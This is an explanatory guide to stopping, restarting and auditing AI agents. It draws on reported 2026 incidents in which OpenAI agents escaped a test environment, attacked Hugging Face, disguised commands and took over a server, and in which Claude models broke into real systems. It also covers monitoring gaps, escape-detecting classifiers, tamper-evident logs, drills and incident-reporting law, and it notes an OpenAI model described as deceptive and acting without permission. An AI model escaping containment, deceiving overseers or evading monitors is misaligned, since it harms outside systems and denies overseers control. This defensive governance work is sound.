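The 300 supervised refunds test whether the repaired agent's error rate is below 1 percent. If the agent still got 1 percent of refunds wrong, the chance of 300 in a row without a mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a clean run is good evidence that the rate is lower, as long as the 300 resemble ordinary refunds. But an agent that gets one refund in 500 wrong would make at least one mistake in about 45 percent of such trials, so the shop should decide beforehand whether a single mistake ends the trial or only prompts an investigation.

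If nobody finds the cause, the operator can still restart the agent with less access, for example by letting it prepare refunds that only a clerk can pay. Repairing the symptom and restoring full access is riskier. OpenAI did this in early July, and its agents were on the public internet again a day after the tests resumed.

### OpenAI's restarts

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many workloads involving Astra to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment research first, since the pause had halted that too.

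Fortune called OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. However, OpenAI had already suspended internal use of a long-running model and built new tests from that model's incidents. During the August pause, the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. It also used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved before restarting the largest run.

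OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. The document does not specify what result would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders could not check the decision. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The same post contains a good example of testing a fix against the original failure, though OpenAI used it to argue for releasing Astra. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test from which the July agents had escaped, and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the July models, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never tried. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a result for one version does not carry over to the next. OpenAI cancelled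 the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead without asking permission.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model in training reached the internet through the misconfiguration described earlier. Evidently, the new requirements were incomplete or OpenAI had not fully applied them. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. After July, it had left a few outside connections open for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services".

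Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's reasons as the tests, the repairs, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems. The company added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or easy to see. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it also cut off internet access during frontier training, a policy still in place on 18 November.

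OpenAI did not announce the October restart until 23 October, so outsiders could not question it for three weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the repairs.

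### Anthropic's restarts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had orders to attack simulated targets, but an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, its own cyber evaluations for a shorter time, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment here is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them.)

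Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) ties each restart to specific measures. Before resuming its own cyber evaluations, the company built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found no escapes from its own sandbox that reached forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited various configuration mistakes.

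For outside evaluations, it asked testers to commit to verifying the isolation before every evaluation, having the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirming that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to go outside its limits.

Most of the reinforcement learning resumed with a similar classifier, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. On 31 August, some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting a better version of the classifier.

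The quality of review matters, because a second person's signature adds little if that person is hurrying to clear a queue. During an earlier freeze of about a month in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for faults and required every repaired one to pass a new certification. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

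| Stop | Published reason to resume | What stayed restricted | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August training pause | Stronger environments, wider monitoring, new requirements | Largest run until 28 August; some smaller runs for longer | METR and Redwood studied the July agents, not the restart |
| OpenAI, September training pause | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Internet access during frontier training | Repairs to production safeguards unverified on 22 October |
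| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Classifier, stronger isolation, rules for testers | Internet access by default | METR review planned |
| Anthropic, training environments | Modified classifier | Environments awaiting review or a new classifier | METR review planned |

Anthropic's reasons for resuming are more specific than those OpenAI gave in August, and a tester could check many of them. OpenAI's October restart followed the more demanding test, in which capable agents actively tried to escape. In each case, the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it was ready. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic resumed while its independent review was still only planned.

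### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries, where a company must set out an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case must explain why the completed tests are sufficient, not just list them.

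OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. One difficulty is that the model changes during training, so the developer has to keep checking that a case written at the start of a run still holds.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarises the procedure. The case for a training run has to cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause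 all affected runs as soon as a discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the case.

The individual veto is the strongest part. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, while a majority will do so only half the time. The veto also leads to more mistaken refusals. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound case in ten, together they block about 27 percent of sound cases. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which is doubtful for executives of one company with the same release date in mind.

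OpenAI published these guidelines three days before training resumed, while it was still putting them into practice. The reports of the restart in The Straits Times, The Tribune and Business Standard mention tests and repairs but no safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its newly introduced processes and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

### The pressure to restart

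Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees are anonymous, and OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. A manager who refuses extra controls to meet a release date will probably also want to restart early.

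Rivals add to the pressure. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It had nevertheless paused its riskier training environments while the rest of the training continued.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. A pause with a fixed end date can expire before the laboratory has found the fault, or continue after it has finished the work. But a laboratory that sets its own standard can also lower it when a competitor releases something. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants tools for coordinating pauses across companies and countries. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggests that Anthropic use its lead to hold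 back its next large models until a rival catches up, a simpler course that only the leader can take without losing much.

An operator can at least compare the cost of one more day with what the day would achieve:

keep the system stopped if (fall in the chance of another failure) × (harm from that failure) > cost of the extra day

Suppose stopping the refund agent costs the shop $1,200 a day in overtime and lost business, and another failure would cost $6,750, as the first did. If a day of testing cuts the chance of failure from 30 percent to 5 percent, it prevents an expected loss of about $1,690, which is more than the day costs. If a second day would only cut the chance from 5 percent to 3 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of $135, so the shop should restart after the first. A laboratory making this calculation has to include harm to outsiders. Hugging Face bore much of the damage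 in July, and counting only OpenAI's own losses would make restarting look worthwhile too soon.

Keeping a system stopped for too long also causes harm. Refunds pile up, and clerks may start using an unapproved chatbot. Staff who have seen a ten-minute problem lead to a three-week outage will also hesitate to order the next stop. To keep a stop from continuing by default, the operator can set a date by which a named person must restart the system, retire it, or extend the stop and give reasons.

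Sometimes the right decision is to retire a system instead of restarting it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI deactivated a research prototype involved in the July attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

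## Recording the stop and preserving the evidence

A prototype that is encrypted and locked away can still be examined later, but it contains no explanation of why somebody stopped it. That explanation goes in the stop record, a protected account of who stopped what, when, on what evidence and with what result. The people involved should write it as events happen, because a few days later, knowing how the incident turned out, they may misremember what they knew when they decided.

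### A complete stop record

The shop's record of stopping its refund agent might look like this. The stop took place on 3 March 2026.

| Field | What to record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | What raised it, and when | Refund monitor, 1:27 p.m.: refunds above the daily limit |
| Evidence seen | What people knew when they decided, with copies | 12 refunds opened, 9 of them to customers who had returned nothing; pattern confirmed at 1:45 p.m. |
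| Person or rule | Who or what ordered the stop | Head of payments, by phone |
| Authority | The entry in the authority table | Refund agent: one confirmed pattern of wrong payments |
| Scope | What to stop and what to leave running | All refunds by the agent; the chatbot keeps answering questions |
| Command | The exact control, and who used it | Engineer on duty set the refund flag to STOP |
| Time of order | When the holder gave the order | 1:57 p.m. |
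| Time of execution | When the control took effect | 2:00 p.m., at the last gateway |
| Confirmed effect | A check from outside the system | Payment company's records, checked at 2:12 p.m. and 1:15 a.m.: no new refunds since 2:00 p.m. |
| Exceptions | Whatever continued or remains unsettled | 60 pending refunds, held from 2:20 p.m.; 10 of unknown status; a nightly retry job, deleted at 2:35 p.m. |
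| Notifications | Who heard, and when | Payment company, 2:15 p.m.; finance director, 2:30 p.m.; vendor, 2:50 p.m. |
| Confirmation | Who reviewed the order | Finance director, 4 March, 9:40 a.m. |
| Restart approval | Who agreed, on what evidence and with what limits | 12 March: head of payments and an accountant who did not work on the fix; new agent decided all 200 old cases correctly; a clerk approves the first 300 refunds |

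The separate times show that the staff took 30 minutes to decide and the control took three minutes to work, so the shop should work on the decision first. A record that gave only "stopped at 2:00 p.m." would not show where the delay was.

When an automatic rule triggers the stop, the record should include the rule's version, its threshold and the value that crossed it, because somebody may change the threshold afterwards. Software can record the times and commands, so people only have to write down their reasons. If they find a mistake later, they should add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

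### Decisions not to stop

A decision to keep a system running needs a record too. When OpenAI's responders let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, they knew about the agents' message board. The leaders of the next response did not, either because nobody had recorded it where they would look or because they did not look. A short note attached to the server's name could have shown them that this was the second alert and what responders had found after the first.

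In the note, the responder should record what evidence they checked, why it seemed insufficient and what would change the decision. Suppose the shop's engineer had cleared an alert on 2 March after opening three refunds and finding all of them correct. If a tenth of the refunds were wrong, a check of three would still find no errors about 73 percent of the time. The engineer should therefore write "three refunds checked" rather than "false alarm", so that a colleague can see how weak the check was.

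Recording only the stops would also be unfair to the people who order them, because managers could review every mistaken stop but few mistaken decisions to wait. Notes on false alarms have to be quick to write, though, since at three minutes each, 100 a day would take five hours. Software should copy in the alert and the list of files the responder opened, so the responder has to write only a sentence.

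### Tamper-evident logging

The people with the most reason to alter a record often work for the company that keeps it. A tamper-evident log lets somebody else detect changes, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character gives a very different code, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

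Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. The procedure has four steps:

1. The logging program gives the new entry a number and a time.
2. It joins the entry to the previous hash, computes the new hash and stores it with the entry.
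3. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the organisation's control, such as a time-stamping service, which returns a signed and dated receipt.
4. Anyone who later checks the log recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the receipts.

Below are four entries from the refund case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash |
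|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:27 p.m., alert | 7c1e |
| 2 | 1:57 p.m., order to stop | 04ab |
| 3 | 2:00 p.m., refund flag in force | e95d |
| 4 | 2:12 p.m., outside check | 31f8 |

If a manager changes the time of the order to 1:37 to make the response look faster, entry 2 no longer matches its hash, 04ab. If he replaces that hash, entry 3 fails because its hash depended on the old one. With full control of the log, he can recompute all the hashes in a fraction of a second and make the log look consistent again, but he cannot change the copy of 31f8 that the outside service holds. The chain alone therefore gives little protection against an insider, but it allows one deposited hash to protect every entry before it.

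| Action | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|
| Changing, deleting or inserting an entry before the last deposit | Yes |
| Changing or deleting an entry after the last deposit | No |
| Deleting the whole log | Yes, but the content is gone unless a copy exists |
| Keeping two versions of the log and depositing hashes of both | Only if somebody compares the deposits |
| Never logging an event | No |
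| Logging a false entry | No |

If the shop deposits a hash every ten minutes, an insider has up to ten minutes to rewrite a new entry. The shop can shorten that window by making an extra deposit whenever somebody orders a stop. A hash by itself does not disclose the entries, so frequent deposits pose little risk to confidentiality.

Investigators need a second source to find events that never reached the log. If the payment company lists 200 refund instructions and the shop's gateway logged 188, 12 bypassed the gateway. A logging program can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so a gap shows when logging stopped.

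False entries are harder to catch. Some of the July agents disguised commands as other commands, and even an intact hash chain would have preserved the false entries. Logging the actual request at the gateway, instead of the agent's description of it, helps catch them. The phone company's records can serve as a check on human entries such as the time of a phone call.

### Who keeps the log

An agent should have no credentials for the storage that holds its log. The harness or gateway can send entries to a separate account, in storage that blocks changes and deletions for a set period, even by administrators. The OpenAI agents that took over an internal server in July could have altered any log that existed only on that server. The sandbox logs that Hugging Face used for its timeline were exposed in the same way.

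Separate teams should run the AI system and administer its log, so that hiding a mistake requires someone from each team. The log also needs its own network path, because stopping an agent includes cutting its connections. If log entries leave by those same connections, the record ends just when investigators need to know whether the stop worked.

### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the gateway logs the end of refunds at 2:00:00 and the payment company logs one more refund at 2:00:02. The refund may have escaped the stop, or one of the clocks may be wrong. Investigators can be sure which of two events came first only if

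difference between the recorded times > error of the first clock + error of the second clock

If the gateway's clock may be off by two seconds and the payment company's by one, a two-second gap between their timestamps doesn't establish which event came first, but a five-second gap would show that the refund came later. Operators should synchronize their clocks to a common time source, log in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and record how far each clock had drifted at the last check.

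The hash chain also fixes the order of entries within one log, even if the clock is wrong. The outside receipts limit when an entry could have been written. If the program copies each receipt into the log, the entries between the 1:50 and 2:00 receipts must have been written between those times, give or take the outside service's error.

### Rolling back without destroying the evidence

The quickest repair may destroy evidence of the cause. For example, an engineer who restores the service by pasting an old prompt over the faulty one deletes the text that investigators need. OpenAI fixed the sycophantic GPT-4o by changing the prompt first and then the model, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the original fault would need the earlier versions of both.

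| Evidence | How it gets lost | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory and temporary files | Ending the process erases them | Cut the connections, pause the agent and copy them before ending it |
| Prompts, tool definitions and settings | Somebody edits them in place | Save every version under a new number |
| Weights | Somebody deletes a withdrawn version to free space | Block deletion and record a hash of the files |
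| Telemetry | Routine deletion after a few weeks | Suspend deletion for the period of the incident |
| A vendor's model | The vendor replaces it under the same name | Ask the vendor the same day to keep it, under a term in the contract |

Most of the work of preserving evidence is best done before an incident. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, and copying it at a gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. If engineers made the copy before stopping the refund agent, the agent would pay about 33 more wrong refunds, at one a minute. If the release system already keeps every version, a rollback only changes which version handles requests, and the faulty one stays in storage.

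Memory is hard to preserve because it is lost when the process ends. If the agent is already cut off from its tools and the network, pausing it for a few minutes to copy its memory does little harm. The operator should end an agent that is still deleting files, even though its memory will be lost. Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to reproduce the fault, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They should save the settings that control this randomness and run each case many times.

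Perez surveyed forty legal instruments and found that none fully specifies what an operator must preserve, although the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would at least cover weights and telemetry.

### The EU's limit on altering a system

European law may restrict a provider's repairs. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

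The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would count any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration. Its factors include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. On that reading, a rollback could count.

The article restricts investigations, and a rollback to end continuing harm is arguably not an investigation. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. However, it makes no explicit exception for emergencies. The safest course is to stop the system with a control that leaves the model and its settings intact (such as a gateway flag), save the faulty version, and send the authority a short notice before changing anything else. The article allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can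 send the notice before it has an explanation.

### How long to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data must meet a more detailed minimum, including logging the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

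Article 12 does not expressly require a record of who ordered a stop or why. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. That is a good reason to keep the stop record separately from the system's automatic logs.

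*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers in paragraph 6. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change either period. A deployer that uses a vendor's hosted system may control few of the logs, so the contract should specify who keeps which logs.

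The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. One example of a reportable infringement in the Commission's draft guidance is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Such a pattern may take a year of decisions to become clear, and by then a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period has deleted half the evidence. Once an alert suggests such a problem, the company should stop deleting the relevant logs.

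These three articles do not apply yet. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data and documents needed to check compliance.

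### Privacy in a log that nobody can edit

Chat logs contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, which a company may have to delete. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would make verification fail. If the company stores the customer's message elsewhere and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the message without making verification fail.

Hashing a message gives little protection if its contents can be guessed. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion a second finds the right one within ten seconds. The company should therefore add a long random number to each message before hashing it, store that number with the message and delete both together. Once both are deleted, nobody can confirm what the message said, so the company should finish its investigation first.

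The stop record rarely needs to include customers' personal details. A session number is enough to identify the conversation, and only investigators need access to its text.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Some stops also trigger a legal deadline for reporting. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. ZwillGen describes these as including model behaviour that causes or materially risks death or serious injury.

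New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*).

| Law and type of incident | In effect from | Clock starts when | Latest report |
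|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most serious incidents | 2 August 2026, but see below | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days |
| EU, a death | As above | As above | 10 days |
| EU, widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | As above | As above | 2 days |
| California, critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 | Developer discovers it | 15 days |
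| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| New York, critical safety incident | 1 January 2027 | Developer determines that it occurred | 72 hours |

The EU time limits for reporting are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the reporting duty.

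The EU duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will probably begin on 2 December 2027, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to an explanation of the original proposal from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

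New York's starting point comes from the governor's memo on the amendments, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. A company could gain time under it by delaying its conclusion. California's word "discovers" also leaves room for argument about when the 15 days begin. If the attack on Hugging Face met California's definition, the period would have ended on 26 July if counted from the break-in, or on 4 August if counted from the day OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

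The stop record should therefore include the time when somebody concluded that the alert was real, such as 1:45 p.m. in the shop's record. A regulator can compare that time with the date of the report. The shop would probably not have to file a report under any of these laws, but the vendor of its model might have to after a more serious incident.

The reports can be brief. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement describing it and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law at CounselStack. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. None of them covers who stopped the system or how long the stop took. California lets developers file an amended report when they learn more, and exempts the reports from its public records law. The state will publish a yearly summary from 2027 without the companies' names,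 so the public will probably learn little about any single stop. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must rest.

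## Testing whether the stop works

An operator that has not yet had an emergency can run a stop drill to get evidence similar to the record of a real stop. In this planned exercise, somebody orders a stop, staff carry it out and an observer times it. Drills differ in how much they disturb the live service and how much staff know beforehand.

### Four kinds of test

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one without touching the system. This is an easy way to find disagreements about who decides. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of an analyst who detects stolen credentials but does not know who can approve disabling the account. An hour's discussion would probably reveal this problem.

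A technical test runs on a copy of the system with invented customers, so engineers can break it as often as they like. But a copy may lack the live system's traffic, leftover settings and connections to other companies. Knight Capital's engineers could have tested their new code on a copy without learning that one live server still held the old code.

In an announced live drill, staff stop the real service at a time they know in advance. If the drill is unannounced, the people on duty learn of the problem only when an alert arrives or a customer complains.

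| Test | Detection | Authority | Execution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Whether staff know what to look for | Whether they agree on who decides | Only what they believe would happen | Missing steps in the plan |
| Technical test in a copy | Whether the monitor notices a planted fault | Usually not tested | Whether the control works, without live traffic | Whether the software restarts correctly |
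| Announced live drill | Whether the live monitor works; staff are already watching | Whether the right person can give the order when ready | How long the live control takes | How long it takes with everyone prepared |
| Unannounced live drill | Whether staff notice during ordinary work | Whether anyone with authority answers | How long the live control takes with the usual staff | Whether the usual staff can manage it |

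Even an unannounced drill tests only a fault that somebody thought of. A drill should begin with the fault rather than the alert, so that it tests detection too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and a fast response to alerts would not have shortened that time.

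Engineers can also use a copy to see whether an agent gets around the stop when told to try. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that recommends having both people and AI systems attack controls before anyone relies on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance limits the use of AI systems to cases where an escape could not harm critical systems. The July attack on Hugging Face supports that limit because it began in a test.

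### A drill for the refund agent

The shop could begin with a discussion exercise, then test the stop in a copy of the system, hold an announced drill, and finally run the unannounced live drill described below.

The test starts on an ordinary Tuesday, with the usual staff on duty and the agent handling its normal 25 or so refunds an hour. The shop has checked that there is no sale that day and that two clerks could take over urgent refunds.

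The shop has created 90 test customers whose orders look normal but who have returned nothing. At 10:00 a.m. the drill's controller injects the fault by giving the agent a wrong returns policy that applies only to these customers. The agent starts issuing them one $50 refund a minute, which more than triples the normal refund rate. The money goes to a bank account the shop owns.

The engineer on duty, the head of payments and the clerks do not know about the drill. The controller, the finance director, an observer and a contact at the payment company do know, and the controller takes no part in the response. The observer takes the times from the payment company's records and the phone log as well as the shop's own system.

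The four times are those of the time budget. The last column shows what the observer might find.

| Time | Starts | Ends | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First wrong refund | Alert reaches the engineer | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Decision | Alert reaches the engineer | Somebody with authority orders the stop | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Execution | Order | Engineer sets the refund flag to STOP | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
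| Propagation | Flag set | Last refund reaches the payment company | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

The shop also fails the drill if the chatbot stops answering questions, if the stop record is incomplete or if one person restarts the agent alone. The drill tests recovery by having staff find and reverse every test refund, and the controller compares their list with her own.

**Safeguards.** The wrong policy expires at 11:30 a.m. even if nobody notices it, and the 90 test refunds can move at most $4,500 between the shop's own accounts. If the stop holds up real refunds for half an hour, about 12 customers wait slightly longer for their money. The controller ends the drill at once if a real incident begins, a real customer receives a wrong refund or the chatbot goes down. She uses a code phrase that staff already know, and they treat the problem as real until they hear it.

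**Follow-up.** In this example the shop misses one pass mark. The shop's rules let the engineer order the stop herself after five minutes, but she kept ringing the head of payments, who didn't answer. To fix this, the shop adds the rule to the text of the alert, makes the head of payments responsible for the change, and runs a second drill within a month. FedScoop recommends this sort of follow-up, in which each delay leads to a specific correction, with a named person responsible for it, and then a retest.

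The second drill should differ from the first. The controller could run it at night, or have a test script use a copied key to pay refunds that the refund flag alone does not stop.

### What repeated success proves

Suppose the shop passes every drill. If each one fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

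upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 299 | 1.0% | Almost 25 years |

After 30 drills without a failure, the stop's true failure rate may well be close to zero, but the drills alone cannot rule out a rate of about 9 percent. With one failure in the 30, they could not rule out a rate of about 15 percent. If engineers then repair the cause, they have changed the system and should start a new count.

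The formula also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies, but most companies prefer to hold drills in office hours. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 percent of all hours. If emergencies arrive at random, a stop that always works in office hours but fails half the time outside them will fail in about 38 percent of emergencies. Thirty drills in office hours would all succeed and would not reveal this problem.

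Drills under the same conditions also tend to give the same result. In the extreme case, they always do, so thirty drills spread over three sets of conditions would count as only three, and the upper bound would be 63 percent. A few drills that vary the hour, the staff, the fault and the part of the system that breaks are therefore more informative than many identical ones. Results also go out of date when the company changes the gateway or the model, or when the people who took part leave.

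Testing the software and the people separately helps. A program can set the stop flag in a copy of the system and check the result in five minutes, so 299 trials take about 25 hours. Engineers can vary the traffic, the region and the network faults between trials. A company can't call its head of payments 299 times for tests, so it will always have less evidence about the people than about the software.

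### Experiments on human overseers

Experiments on how people supervise AI can fill part of that gap. Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to supervising an agent. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the visible checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

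Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Advanced programmers fixed it more often than beginners (57 percent against 17 percent), but people who often used AI agents did no better than others. A responder's confidence that an agent is behaving well is therefore weak evidence, and an operator should ask what the responder checked and for how long.

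A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group included only six people, and two more successes would have raised its rate from 9 to 27 percent, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a drill held just after an incident will make staff look more alert than they usually are.

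After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed every participant how their solutions had done. The share of hidden faults fixed rose from 28 percent in those tasks to 51 percent in the last three. People may monitor better once they have seen what they missed, which would be a reason to share drill results with the staff involved. But the rise may also be due to practice, and the two effects can't be separated because every participant got the feedback.

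Time pressure seems to make the errors caused by wrong AI advice larger but not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. That rate was about the same with and without the limit. But under the limit, the experts relied more on the AI, and their answers were further from the truth when its estimates misled them.

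The same thing could happen to a responder who has half an hour to judge an alert and receives an AI investigator's opinion that it is harmless. She could write down her own view before reading the AI's, which would at least show when the AI changed her mind.

Other studies have mixed findings on how common the bias is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of 9 percent or less among both cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. An engineer responsible for a live service has more reason to check, so the higher laboratory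 rates may not apply to her.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Extra work probably also makes people less likely to stop an agent, so ordering a stop should take no more steps than letting the agent continue. For example, if a responder can dismiss an alert with one click, they should not have to fill in a form to stop the agent.

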